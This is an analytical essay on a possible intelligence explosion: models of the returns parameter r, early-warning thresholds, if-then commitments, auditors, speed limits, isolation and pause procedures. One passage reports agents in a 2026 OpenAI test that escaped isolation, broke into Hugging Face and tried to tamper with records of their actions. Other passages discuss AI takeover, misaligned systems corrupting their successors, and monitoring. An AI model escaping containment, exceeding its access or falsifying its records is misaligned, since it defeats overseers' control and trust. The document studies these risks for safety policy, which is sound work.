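# Early warnings and advance precautions for a possible intelligence explosion

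## What an intelligence explosion is, and what a warning could do

An intelligence explosion is a possible period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress take months or less. Nobody has seen one. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century, and it became a practical matter once AI companies began handing parts of their own research to the systems they build. In November 2026 a company declared for the first time that AI-driven acceleration had crossed a threshold it had set in advance. There is no agreed speed at which fast progress becomes an explosion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call any such line "fairly arbitrary" in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and do not draw one.

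*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes an intelligence explosion from two related terms. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is the mechanism; an intelligence explosion is the process it may drive; and the singularity is the supposed end state. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all the work, or where the gains soon fade. By that definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago, since AI has already helped researchers find better training algorithms and write the code for new AI systems.

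### Good's argument

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

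That last sentence includes the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) reprinted the condition, but most people who quote Good leave it out, as Gizmodo noted. Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He hoped to learn from the machine how to control it, but that only works if the machine is already docile when somebody asks, so whatever makes it docile has to come before the explosion.

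Good seems to have seen this as a reason for early work. In 1970 he wrote that he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards by 1980, and he proposed an association to do this, according to lukeprog's timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012).

The argument is weakest at the word "unquestionably". Designing a better machine is only one step, and an explosion needs many steps in quick succession. Each step might be harder than the last. Whether the steps speed up or slow down depends on how each improvement affects the next.

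### The loop and its three forms

Suppose a company has a system that can do everything its human researchers do at a computer: choose a question, design an experiment, write the code, run it and interpret the result. Training that system took a huge amount of compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI models), but running one copy takes very little, so the same chips can afterwards run many copies at once. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the number at probably hundreds of thousands for a leading model of that time, and at many millions within a few years.

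The copies then work on software, meaning everything in an AI system except the hardware: the model's design, the training method, the data, and the surrounding programs that let a model use tools. When they find an improvement, the next system needs less computing power to run or does better work. Either way, the same chips supply more research labour, which goes into finding the next improvement.

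The loop can speed up AI progress before AI R&D automation (AI doing the research and engineering that produces new AI) is complete. If AI handles 95% of the tasks, the human researchers can all work on the remaining 5%, which then get twenty times as much effort as they do today. The loop could also be weak when AI can first do the whole job. Those first systems may need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Forethought calculates that ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, though more efficient software would later increase how much they could do.

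Better software is one of three routes by which AI can improve AI. Davidson and colleagues describe two more loops that run through hardware, and the three differ mostly in how long one turn takes:

- In the software loop, the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. Adjustments after training take much less time.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips for existing factories to make. New designs can go into production within weeks, but matching the stock of chips already in use might take a year.
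- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, mine the materials and run the plants. A new factory takes years.

They expect automation to reach the loops in that order, because software research is entirely virtual and AI companies hold the data on how their own staff work, while chip production needs advanced robotics. An explosion might therefore come from software alone, from software and chip design together, or from the whole industrial chain. The later forms are slower to start but, they think, more likely to keep accelerating.

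An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be harder to detect early than one that needed new chip factories, which are large, slow to build and visible. It could happen on chips that a company already owns, inside its own data centres. Forethought adds that much proposed AI regulation tracks hardware or training compute, and that these measures would quickly go out of date if progress came from software.

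### When the loop accelerates

In the software loop, better AI software supplies more research labour, but each further improvement takes more labour because researchers make the easy discoveries first. The returns parameter, r, measures the balance between these effects. It is the number of times AI software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done in the field doubles. Software quality has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when the existing AI researchers have improved by an amount that helps research equally.

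The condition for acceleration follows in three steps.

1. If one doubling of total research input yields r doublings of software, then one doubling of software needs 1/r doublings of input. The total must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Since every software doubling multiplies the total by that same factor, the work that goes into each doubling is also 2^(1/r) times the work that went into the one before.
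3. With compute fixed and research fully automated, the labour available is proportional to software quality, so each doubling has twice the labour of the one before. Dividing the work by the labour, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as its predecessor.

That factor is below 1, and progress accelerates, exactly when r is above 1. Starting from a first doubling of six months:

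| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | about 20 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | about 27 years |

Ten doublings are a thousandfold improvement, so small differences in r lead to very different futures. Current estimates do not settle whether r is above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, such estimates rest on very imperfect measures of research input and output.

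At r = 2 the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many would fit into the first 20.5 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. The formula can fit real progress for a long time and still stop holding before that point, just as an exponential curve can fit a population's growth until the food runs out.

The model leaves out several things that determine where it would break down. One is the time one turn of the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. At r = 2 the fourth doubling would take 2.1 months, which is already shorter than a three-month training run. Ord shows that progress can still be faster than exponential if the generation time stays fixed, because each generation can bring a bigger improvement than the last. But progress cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Forethought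 replies that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for both training and experiments, so researchers could use some of the gains to shorten training runs, reducing the delay but sacrificing some progress.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and a million researchers working side by side duplicate one another's efforts. Davidson and Houlden allow for both with a further parameter, p, which turns the factor into 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The table uses p = 1. At p = 0.5, the second doubling takes about 5.0 months at r = 2 and about 7.0 months at r = 0.7. A lower p therefore brings both cases closer to steady growth, but progress still accelerates at r = 2 and slows at r = 0.7. They also let r fall as software nears a ceiling, which they place between six and sixteen factors of ten above the first systems to automate AI research. They say this range involves a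 fair amount of guesswork.

Other omissions make the formula underestimate progress. It leaves out growth in compute, which would probably continue. It also leaves out the initial speed of progress, because r describes only how the pace changes. Davidson and Houlden expect full automation to immediately speed up software progress by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Progress could therefore be fast even if r is below 1. In a case Forethought works through, the first doubling takes one month and r is only 0.7. Progress slows from the outset, but software still improves about thirtyfold within a year.

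The calculation also starts from a stage that AI may not have reached. Zhang and colleagues report that most present attempts to have AI systems improve themselves without outside feedback level off quickly. But much of their evidence comes from single models revising their own answers in 2023 and 2024, which is very different from a company's research programme. The formula also leaves out human decisions, such as halting a training run to check that a new system is safe, and government intervention.

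### The parts of an early-warning strategy

An early-warning strategy is a plan to let AI research continue, watch for signs of an approaching explosion, and act when they appear. It needs an indicator, a quantity that should change as an explosion approaches, such as the time software takes to double or the share of AI research that AI does. It also needs a threshold, a level of the indicator set in advance that triggers a response. Forethought suggests software progress at five times its recent pace as an example, with a buffer.

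The response consists of safeguards (technical, organisational or legal measures that prevent or limit harm), which have to exist before the threshold is crossed. Ord's candidates include careful monitoring, meaningful human control, a limit on how much capabilities may rise per month, enforced pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on certain methods. A company or government that promises to take such a step if the threshold is crossed has made an if-then commitment.

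Finally, the lead time between the warning and the danger must be long enough to notice the change, agree on what it means, and carry out the response. In the r = 2 example, a threshold of twice the starting pace, or a doubling in three months, is met when the third doubling ends in month 13, about seven months before the formula reaches infinity. A threshold of five times the starting pace is first met when the sixth doubling ends, around month 18, which leaves about two and a half months. If full automation brings an eightfold jump, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, progress passes the fivefold mark before or during the switch to full automation, so useful warnings have to come while people still do part of the work.

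Lower thresholds give earlier warnings but more false alarms. Pace alone is also an ambiguous sign early on, because a one-off jump and the start of an explosion can have the same first doubling and differ only in later ones. At r = 1.2, the second doubling takes 5.3 months instead of six, and detecting that difference of about three weeks requires precise measurements of software quality. A lagging indicator, which shows acceleration only after it has happened, uses up the lead time it is supposed to provide. Forethought warns that clear signs might come too late for the necessary changes, so it wants strong technical safeguards in place before companies automate their research.

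A forecast can help people decide how much to prepare, but unlike an early-warning strategy, it doesn't commit anyone to act. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that software progress after full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. An early-warning strategy can work without a date or a probability, as long as the indicator changes early enough and someone acts on it. A ban needs no warning because it applies whatever the indicators show, but it imposes its burdens from the first day, even if the danger never comes.

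People who have thought about a possible intelligence explosion take three broad positions. Some want to watch for signs of one and build safeguards now, so that these are ready if a threshold is crossed. Others expect the world to avoid one because research will get harder, physical bottlenecks will hold progress back, or people will choose to slow down. A third group wants to stop the development of more advanced AI before any sign appears, rather than depend on a warning.

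## The case for preparing in advance

One objection to building safeguards now is that, if AI is about to become far better than people at research, there is little reason to spend the years before that on problems the AI could soon solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) answer this objection at length in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and concede part of it.

Advocates of preparing in advance expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in about a decade. People would then face large, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, about how to stop small groups from seizing power with AI, how to control new weapons, what rights to give digital beings, and who may claim resources in space. Sceptics reply that only alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, matters today. They argue that if the first superintelligence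 (an AI far more capable than any person) is badly misaligned, it will take over and the other decisions will never come up, whereas an aligned one can help with all of them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with the sceptic in some cases. Extra money to search for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon search much faster, because the early work helps only until then. They also see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology or technologies for reshaping human preferences, beyond having a few people who know the subjects, because these technologies will probably arrive late in an explosion. But they think the sceptic is wrong about problems that arrive before trustworthy AI can help, and about problems where the chance to act disappears before then.

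### Early problems and closing windows

A power grab is a clear example of a problem that could arrive before AI can help solve it. Taking over a country requires less capable AI when the plotters already have money, soldiers or political office than when an AI acts alone, so this danger probably comes before the danger of AI takeover. If the plotters succeed, they also control the more capable AI that comes later, and nobody else can use it to restore the balance of power. AI may also be able to distort public debate before anyone can use AI to manage the damage.

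Physical processes can cause the same mismatch. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) compares viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus then copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine. Defence may keep up with attack better in cybersecurity, where both sides can work at the speed of AI, though organisations may still be slow to install fixes. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

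Chances to act can close early for reasons that have little to do with how capable AI is at the time, such as when early rules set lasting precedents. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Another reason to prepare early is that treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligent advice might not shorten that by much. People also need time to learn enough to make good decisions, and the politicians and chief executives in charge during an intelligence explosion may have started their jobs years earlier.

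The third reason is that people bargain differently before they know who will win. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reaches superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to sign. This argument is attractive but hard to act on, because the promise has to bind the winner when others are least able to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that such a deal is possible in principle.

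The case for preparing in advance assumes that human decisions would not speed up along with technology. In one thought experiment, the last century happens ten times as fast while people still make decisions at their usual speed. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a 24-hour limit would have led to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

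The thought experiment also points to a weakness in the case for preparation. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main developments, so people who plan for particular technologies may pick the wrong ones. Partly for this reason, they favour measures that improve decisions in general. For example, governments could remove procurement rules that would stop officials from using advanced AI when they need it. Getting that help even a few months earlier could matter a great deal if events were moving fast.

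### Why safeguards should come before automation

Forethought reaches a similar conclusion from the software loop itself. A safeguard adequate for the system that starts the loop may be inadequate for the system the loop produces a few months later. Ordinary software improvements would be enough to cause this, without a sudden jump in capability, if each one helped to produce the next.

The worry also doesn't depend on r being above 1. In Forethought's example with r at 0.7, the thirtyfold gain may be similar to the yearly improvement in leading systems when Forethought was writing. But it would start from systems that can already do all of AI research, which makes the same rate of progress more dangerous.

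If a company waits until its research is automated to work on safeguards, most of that work will be done by the same AI systems the safeguards have to check. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity and the expertise to find faults in it. A misaligned system could also corrupt the training of its successors.

Chan and colleagues accept that automated researchers might speed up safety work too. But people need a way to tell good safety work from bad before they can rely on it, and the paper describes reliable oversight of AI by AI as an unsolved problem. Recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee.

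### Paying only if the danger appears

People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming have little reason to accept burdensome precautions now. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky proposed that developers commit in advance to precautions that apply only if a model has a specified dangerous ability. His running example is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. If a model can do this, its developer must make sure that users can't easily get such help from it. Until it can, the developer delays the model's release or, if necessary, its development.

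The delay is the most burdensome part of the promise, and it is required only if a test shows the dangerous ability. People who disagree about the danger can therefore make the same promise, because the sceptics expect that they will never have to delay. A company could similarly promise that if AI systems can do all of its research without people, it will not let them do so until it can monitor them reliably.

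Someone still has to develop the test, run it often enough and work out the safeguard before the test comes back positive. If the safeguard isn't ready by then, the company can only delay, and delay is the part of the plan its competitors and investors will most want it to drop. Chan and colleagues propose much the same approach for governments, which would prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Both approaches depend on having enough time between the evidence and the danger.

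### How much time a warning gives

Suppose that r is 2, that the first software doubling after the signal takes six months, and that danger lies four doublings away. The fourth doubling is only an assumption, since nobody knows where the danger would begin. Each doubling takes 2^(1/2 − 1), or about 0.71, times as long as the one before:

6 + 4.24 + 3 + 2.12 ≈ 15.4 months

A safeguard that takes 18 months to build would be more than two months late, although someone who assumed a constant pace would expect to have 24 months and think there were six to spare. If the indicator lags by six months, only about nine months remain when people first see the signal.

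| r | Signal to danger | An 18-month safeguard is ready | Time left if the signal lags by six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.4 months | 2.6 months late | 9.4 months |
| 1.2 | 20.4 months | 2.4 months early | 14.4 months |
| 1 | 24 months | 6 months early | 18 months |
| 0.7 | 39.6 months | 21.6 months early | 33.6 months |

If r is 1.2, the median estimate from Davidson and Houlden, the same safeguard is ready in time as long as the signal lags by less than about two and a half months. If r is 2, a signal has to come about six doublings before the danger to give 18 months' notice, compared with three at a constant pace. No signal at that starting pace can give more than 20.5 months' notice, because the formula reaches infinity by then, so work on a safeguard that takes two years to build would have to start earlier.

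Chan and colleagues work through a case based on averages of published estimates. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. With those figures, the first four doublings take about 12.5 months.

Chan and colleagues say that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to build, but they don't give a figure for each. Pachocki expects a fully automated research system by 2028, and in May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen (2026), who reports both forecasts, cautions readers to consider their source, since both men work for companies that sell AI. If the forecasts are right, a safeguard that takes two years to build and is started in December 2026 might be ready just as it becomes necessary, or slightly late. There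 would be plenty of time to build it if the forecasts are five years too early.

### The minimum inside a company

In 2024 a group of scientists from several countries proposed a red line: AI systems should not be able to improve themselves or one another unless people explicitly approve and take part. Pan, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, point out that nobody had made clear what meaningful approval would require. They recommend four measures for the stage at which AI agents do much of AI development or greatly speed it up:

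- Developers keep a thorough understanding of how they train, test and check their systems, even when AI does most of that work.
- They build tools that detect AI agents misusing the company's computers, for instance by starting a training run without permission.
- They quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that comes from new capabilities.
- They secure their most important software against theft, by AI systems as well as by people.

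The first measure requires staff who can follow automated research, and a record detailed enough for them to check. The second requires a log of what every agent runs. The third requires a government office that can understand a disclosure and act on it. The fourth probably takes the longest, because security on that scale involves buildings, hardware and staff vetting as well as code.

These measures might do little to slow an intelligence explosion, and a company could follow all four and still go through one. But Pan and colleagues offer them as a bare minimum, and a short list is easier for rivals to agree on. Researchers from Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write the proposal, so it is not only a Western one.

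### Reports and embedded auditors

Governments need to know what is happening before they can activate any precautions. Evidence of an approaching intelligence explosion would first appear inside AI companies, which use their newest systems on their own research before selling them. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify which indicators to report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but coverage is uneven.

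One proposal is to require companies to give governments and outside auditors three kinds of information. To estimate whether an explosion is likely, auditors need to know how a company divides its spending among people, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research. To detect the start of one, they need to know how much of the research AI does and how fast AI is improving. To judge the risk of losing control, they need to know who decides to give AI systems more responsibility, how the company oversees those systems, and what has gone wrong so far.

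Auditors could also work inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding evaluators with the same access as employees. His essay called for slower capability growth so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Anthropic had begun working with some embedded evaluators by the time he published a second essay eleven weeks later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

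That shows how quickly a willing company can let evaluators in. A compulsory system would take longer because it needs a law, standard definitions of the indicators, and enough qualified people who don't work for the companies. Such experts are scarce, and the companies can pay them more than a government can.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Companies can also stop inviting outside evaluators. In his second essay, Amodei partly addresses this by calling for legislation, which would take the choice away from the companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, says that government or licensed outside bodies would do the proposed testing and could block both releases and internal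 training. Legislation would still leave open a version of Karpf's question, which is how much say the industry should have in writing the rules.

### Conditions for continued development

Auditors can see a danger, but they need rules that say what happens next. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments make further development or deployment depend on conditions such as reliable monitoring of automated research, or wider consultation. Three of Amodei's five principles would put such conditions into law for companies at or near the frontier:

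- A company would assess the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release.
- Government or licensed testers would examine the model and could stop the company from going on.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security had not improved to match.

The third principle is in effect a legally binding if-then commitment. The other two are the embedded evaluators and a speed limit. Amodei also wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed. Companies that complied with the new rules would still be liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care.

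A test that can show that a safeguard works is the hardest thing to build in advance. Regulators can write a threshold in a few months, but they can't enforce a requirement for adequate monitoring if nobody knows how to measure adequacy. Nobody has published a timetable for developing such tests, and money alone may not speed up the work.

Governments could also misuse the power. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly designed rule that lets a government slow every company except its favourite. They say policymakers should weigh this risk, and the benefits lost by delaying progress, against the risk of an unchecked explosion. But weighing the risks doesn't protect anyone from a government that means to abuse the rule. Published criteria, and courts that can review a decision to block a model, would offer more protection.

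Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the legislation but challenges the assumption behind it. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If the assumption is wrong, a model could meet every condition that anyone knows how to write and still be dangerous. Amodei replies that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He considers a general stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

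### Speed limits

A speed limit, such as a cap on how much capabilities may rise within a given period, is meant to preserve the lead time itself. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, lists a speed limit among its main proposals. In the example where r is 2, a cap that kept every software doubling at six months would restore the full 24 months.

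Forethought describes a rougher way to reach the same result. People might tighten the rules whenever progress looked too fast and relax them whenever it looked too slow, much as governments did with restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Progress could then stay close to a steady exponential without anyone planning it.

A cap on the pace of AI progress requires a way to measure that pace, and no good measure exists yet. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how a single measure should weigh gains in efficiency against new abilities. If lawmakers chose the wrong measure, companies could speed up in ways it didn't capture.

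Amodei proposes a waiting period, which avoids much of this difficulty. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Regulators would still have to decide which models count, but they wouldn't need to measure exactly how much better each one was. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Safety and security staff can use the new model during that time, which gives their work a short head start. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

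A waiting period sets a minimum time for each turn of the loop. By Ord's argument, this means progress cannot become infinite in a finite time, but it can still accelerate.

The length of the wait makes a large difference. If each doubling in the r = 2 example comes from one new model, and research stops entirely during each wait, the results are:

| Wait after each model | Signal to danger | An 18-month safeguard is ready |
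|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 months | 2.6 months late |
| 14 days | 17.2 months | 0.8 months late |
| 60 days | 23.3 months | 5.3 months early |
| 90 days | 27.2 months | 9.2 months early |

These figures overstate the benefit, because the company's older models would keep doing research during the wait. A 14-day wait is too short to make the safeguard work, but the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require might still be enough.

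In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was suggesting slowing to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the take-off of recursive self-improvement from the point of greatest danger. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. Häggström is right that the wait is a weak safeguard in its own right, but Amodei presents it as a first small step, and it does at least give a company practice in holding back a finished model.

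Longer waits raise the separate problem of competition with China. According to Parekh's summary of Amodei's essay, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Over six generations, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. Amodei replies that the United States can restrain China in other ways, mainly by tightening controls on chip exports, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. Their view seems right for a 14-day wait. With the longer waits, American companies could lose their whole lead unless Chinese progress slowed too, and export controls alone might not achieve that.

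### Isolation and the option to stop

Other safeguards deal with a system that is already dangerous. Chan and colleagues want companies to run some evaluations and automated research in isolation, for example on air-gapped networks, which are not connected to outside networks. Isolation makes a model harder to steal and helps contain a system that tries to escape.

An incident from the summer of 2026 illustrates the case for air gaps. OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. If the test environment had been truly air-gapped, the agents would have had no internet connection to find.

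Isolation requires separate hardware, secure rooms, and a way to bring data and software in without letting anything out. A company can set aside part of an existing data centre fairly quickly, and Parekh reports that Anthropic already keeps its most sensitive models on restricted clusters. Building a new secure facility would probably take years. Researchers would work more slowly without online tools and outside data, so a company that skipped the precaution would gain an advantage. Chan and colleagues limit the burden by asking for isolation only in certain cases. A legal requirement would keep careful companies from falling behind careless domestic rivals, but not behind foreign ones.

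If isolation fails, somebody has to be able to stop the work. Chan and colleagues propose that governments, data centre operators and AI companies agree on procedures for incidents, including a way to pause particular research workloads. To pause a workload, an operator must know which of its thousands of machines are running it, and a named official must have the authority to order the pause. Operators could probably write and rehearse such a procedure within months, but giving an official the legal authority would take longer.

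An official with the power to stop research might halt valuable work because of a false alarm, or might not act at all because a mistake looks too harmful. Both errors are less likely if the official can pause a single experiment, which is much less disruptive than closing a data centre. The operator could also keep the experiment's data so that researchers can resume if the alarm turns out to be false. But pausing the experiment is not enough if copies of the system are already running on computers elsewhere.

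### Agreements that rivals can check

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead to another. Chan and colleagues add that the prospect of one state gaining a decisive lead could tempt its rivals to threaten or attack it first. They want governments to negotiate limits on destabilising uses of AI, share information about incidents, and make clear in advance whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research.

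Any agreement to limit the pace requires each side to check that the other is keeping to it. This is difficult if software alone can drive an explosion, because inspectors couldn't detect it by counting chips or looking for new factories. They would need a way to tell what the owner is using the chips for without learning its military or commercial secrets.

Researchers can develop and test such methods now, even if no government is ready to sign anything. If they wait for a crisis, the time needed to invent the tools will add to the years needed to negotiate a treaty. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a broader argument from a paper on American strategy by the research institute RAND. Since nobody knows which policy will turn out best, RAND recommends spending money now to keep several open, including money for verification technology.

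Many people doubt that the United States and China would ever reach such an agreement, or keep it. Better tools can't create the political will, but they can remove one of the main reasons for refusing, which is that the other side might cheat without anyone noticing. The two governments have also made a small start. Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

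### Emergency plans

Emergency plans require the fewest resources of the proposals. Chan and colleagues want governments to write them for sudden job losses, international crises and the loss of control over an AI system, and to run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. A government could have a first version within months. Its officials would also need to know how to use advanced AI safely in their own work, or they would make decisions too slowly to keep up with the crisis.

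War games help with two common complaints about advance plans, that they describe the wrong emergency and that they go unused once written. The games give officials practice and show them where a plan fails. Predicting the right crisis may matter less than having the people involved work out beforehand who has the authority to give which orders.

Some of the preparations would be worth having even if AI progress never accelerated. Chan and colleagues suggest legally limiting how governments use AI, and giving citizens and civil society access to capable systems so that they can detect and contest abuses. They also want more funding for medical countermeasures against biological attacks designed with AI. The factories and distribution networks for these take a long time to build, and they could also help against a natural epidemic.

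## The case for expecting it to be avoided

Most of these preparations are unnecessary if no intelligence explosion is coming, and many people who know AI well expect none. Some think limits on research will stop the loop from accelerating. Some think people will prevent an explosion or choose not to start one. Others think AI will spread slowly enough for laws, firms and habits to adjust, as they have to earlier inventions. The same person may hold all of these views, but evidence against one need not weaken the others.

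### Diminishing returns to research

The philosopher David Thorstad gives a careful version of the argument from limits in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He targets the claim that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses any human. Thorstad argues that such a strong claim about growth needs strong evidence and that its proponents have supplied very little, though he doesn't try to show that such growth is impossible.

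His reasons for doubt come mostly from experience in other fields. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A process with many necessary steps can't go faster than its slowest one. Chips eventually run into physical limits. Ability tends to rise much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in playing strength.

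Thorstad also responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, who pointed out in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that fairly small differences in ability between people, such as that between Turing and an average person, lead to large differences in what they can design. Thorstad answers that such comparisons support one step of improvement at best, which leaves the same gap as Good's argument.

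The standard example of ideas getting harder to find is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it looks. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is about four doublings of research effort. Density doubled roughly 20 times over the same period, so each doubling of effort produced around five doublings of density, which puts r for chips at around 5. Progress did not accelerate, because denser chips did not add to the number of chip researchers. If they had, returns this high would have been more than enough to accelerate it.

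The chess example has a different weakness: whether it shows diminishing returns depends on the scale used to measure strength. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure, the odds of beating an opponent, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence. This doesn't strengthen the case for an explosion, because the curves used to argue for one also depend on the choice of scale.

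Other sceptics rely on the historical record. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) observed that sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had seen sustained self-improvement. Yearly spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6. But gains on MMLU have to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100%. The article also appeared a year before METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured faster progress at Anthropic and guessed that AI had caused most of it.

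### What estimates of r can settle

Researchers estimate r to find out whether returns diminish too fast for an explosion. They often calculate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency doubles every ten months and inputs double every twelve, r is 1.2.

Few fields have good enough records to estimate r. In a 2024 survey of methods, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it for several kinds of software. Their estimate was just under 1 for a leading chess program and above 1 for most of the others, with wide margins of error. None of these programs is much like a large language model, which partly explains why Davidson and Houlden's range is so wide. Research input is also hard to measure, because it includes the researchers' skill and the compute for their experiments, and AI companies publish little about either.

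Efficiency gains may also be smaller than they look. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new algorithms help only a little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Companies keep increasing the size of their training runs, so part of the efficiency they credit to better algorithms comes from greater scale. During a software explosion, compute would stay roughly fixed, so that part of the gain would disappear.

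Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations, and a better one in 2026 with three times as many. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would take 10^26 operations, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tests the new methods with only 10^25 operations, the old methods need just 2.5 times as much compute to match them. He concludes that the bias exists but is probably small, because companies are likely to measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

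Even a small bias could change the answer, though. Since r is a ratio of growth rates, the correction in this example multiplies it by log 2.5 / log 3.33, or about 0.76. An uncorrected estimate of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, changing the prediction from acceleration to slowdown. Frequent measurement would make the correction smaller, but any small error could matter when the estimate is this close to 1.

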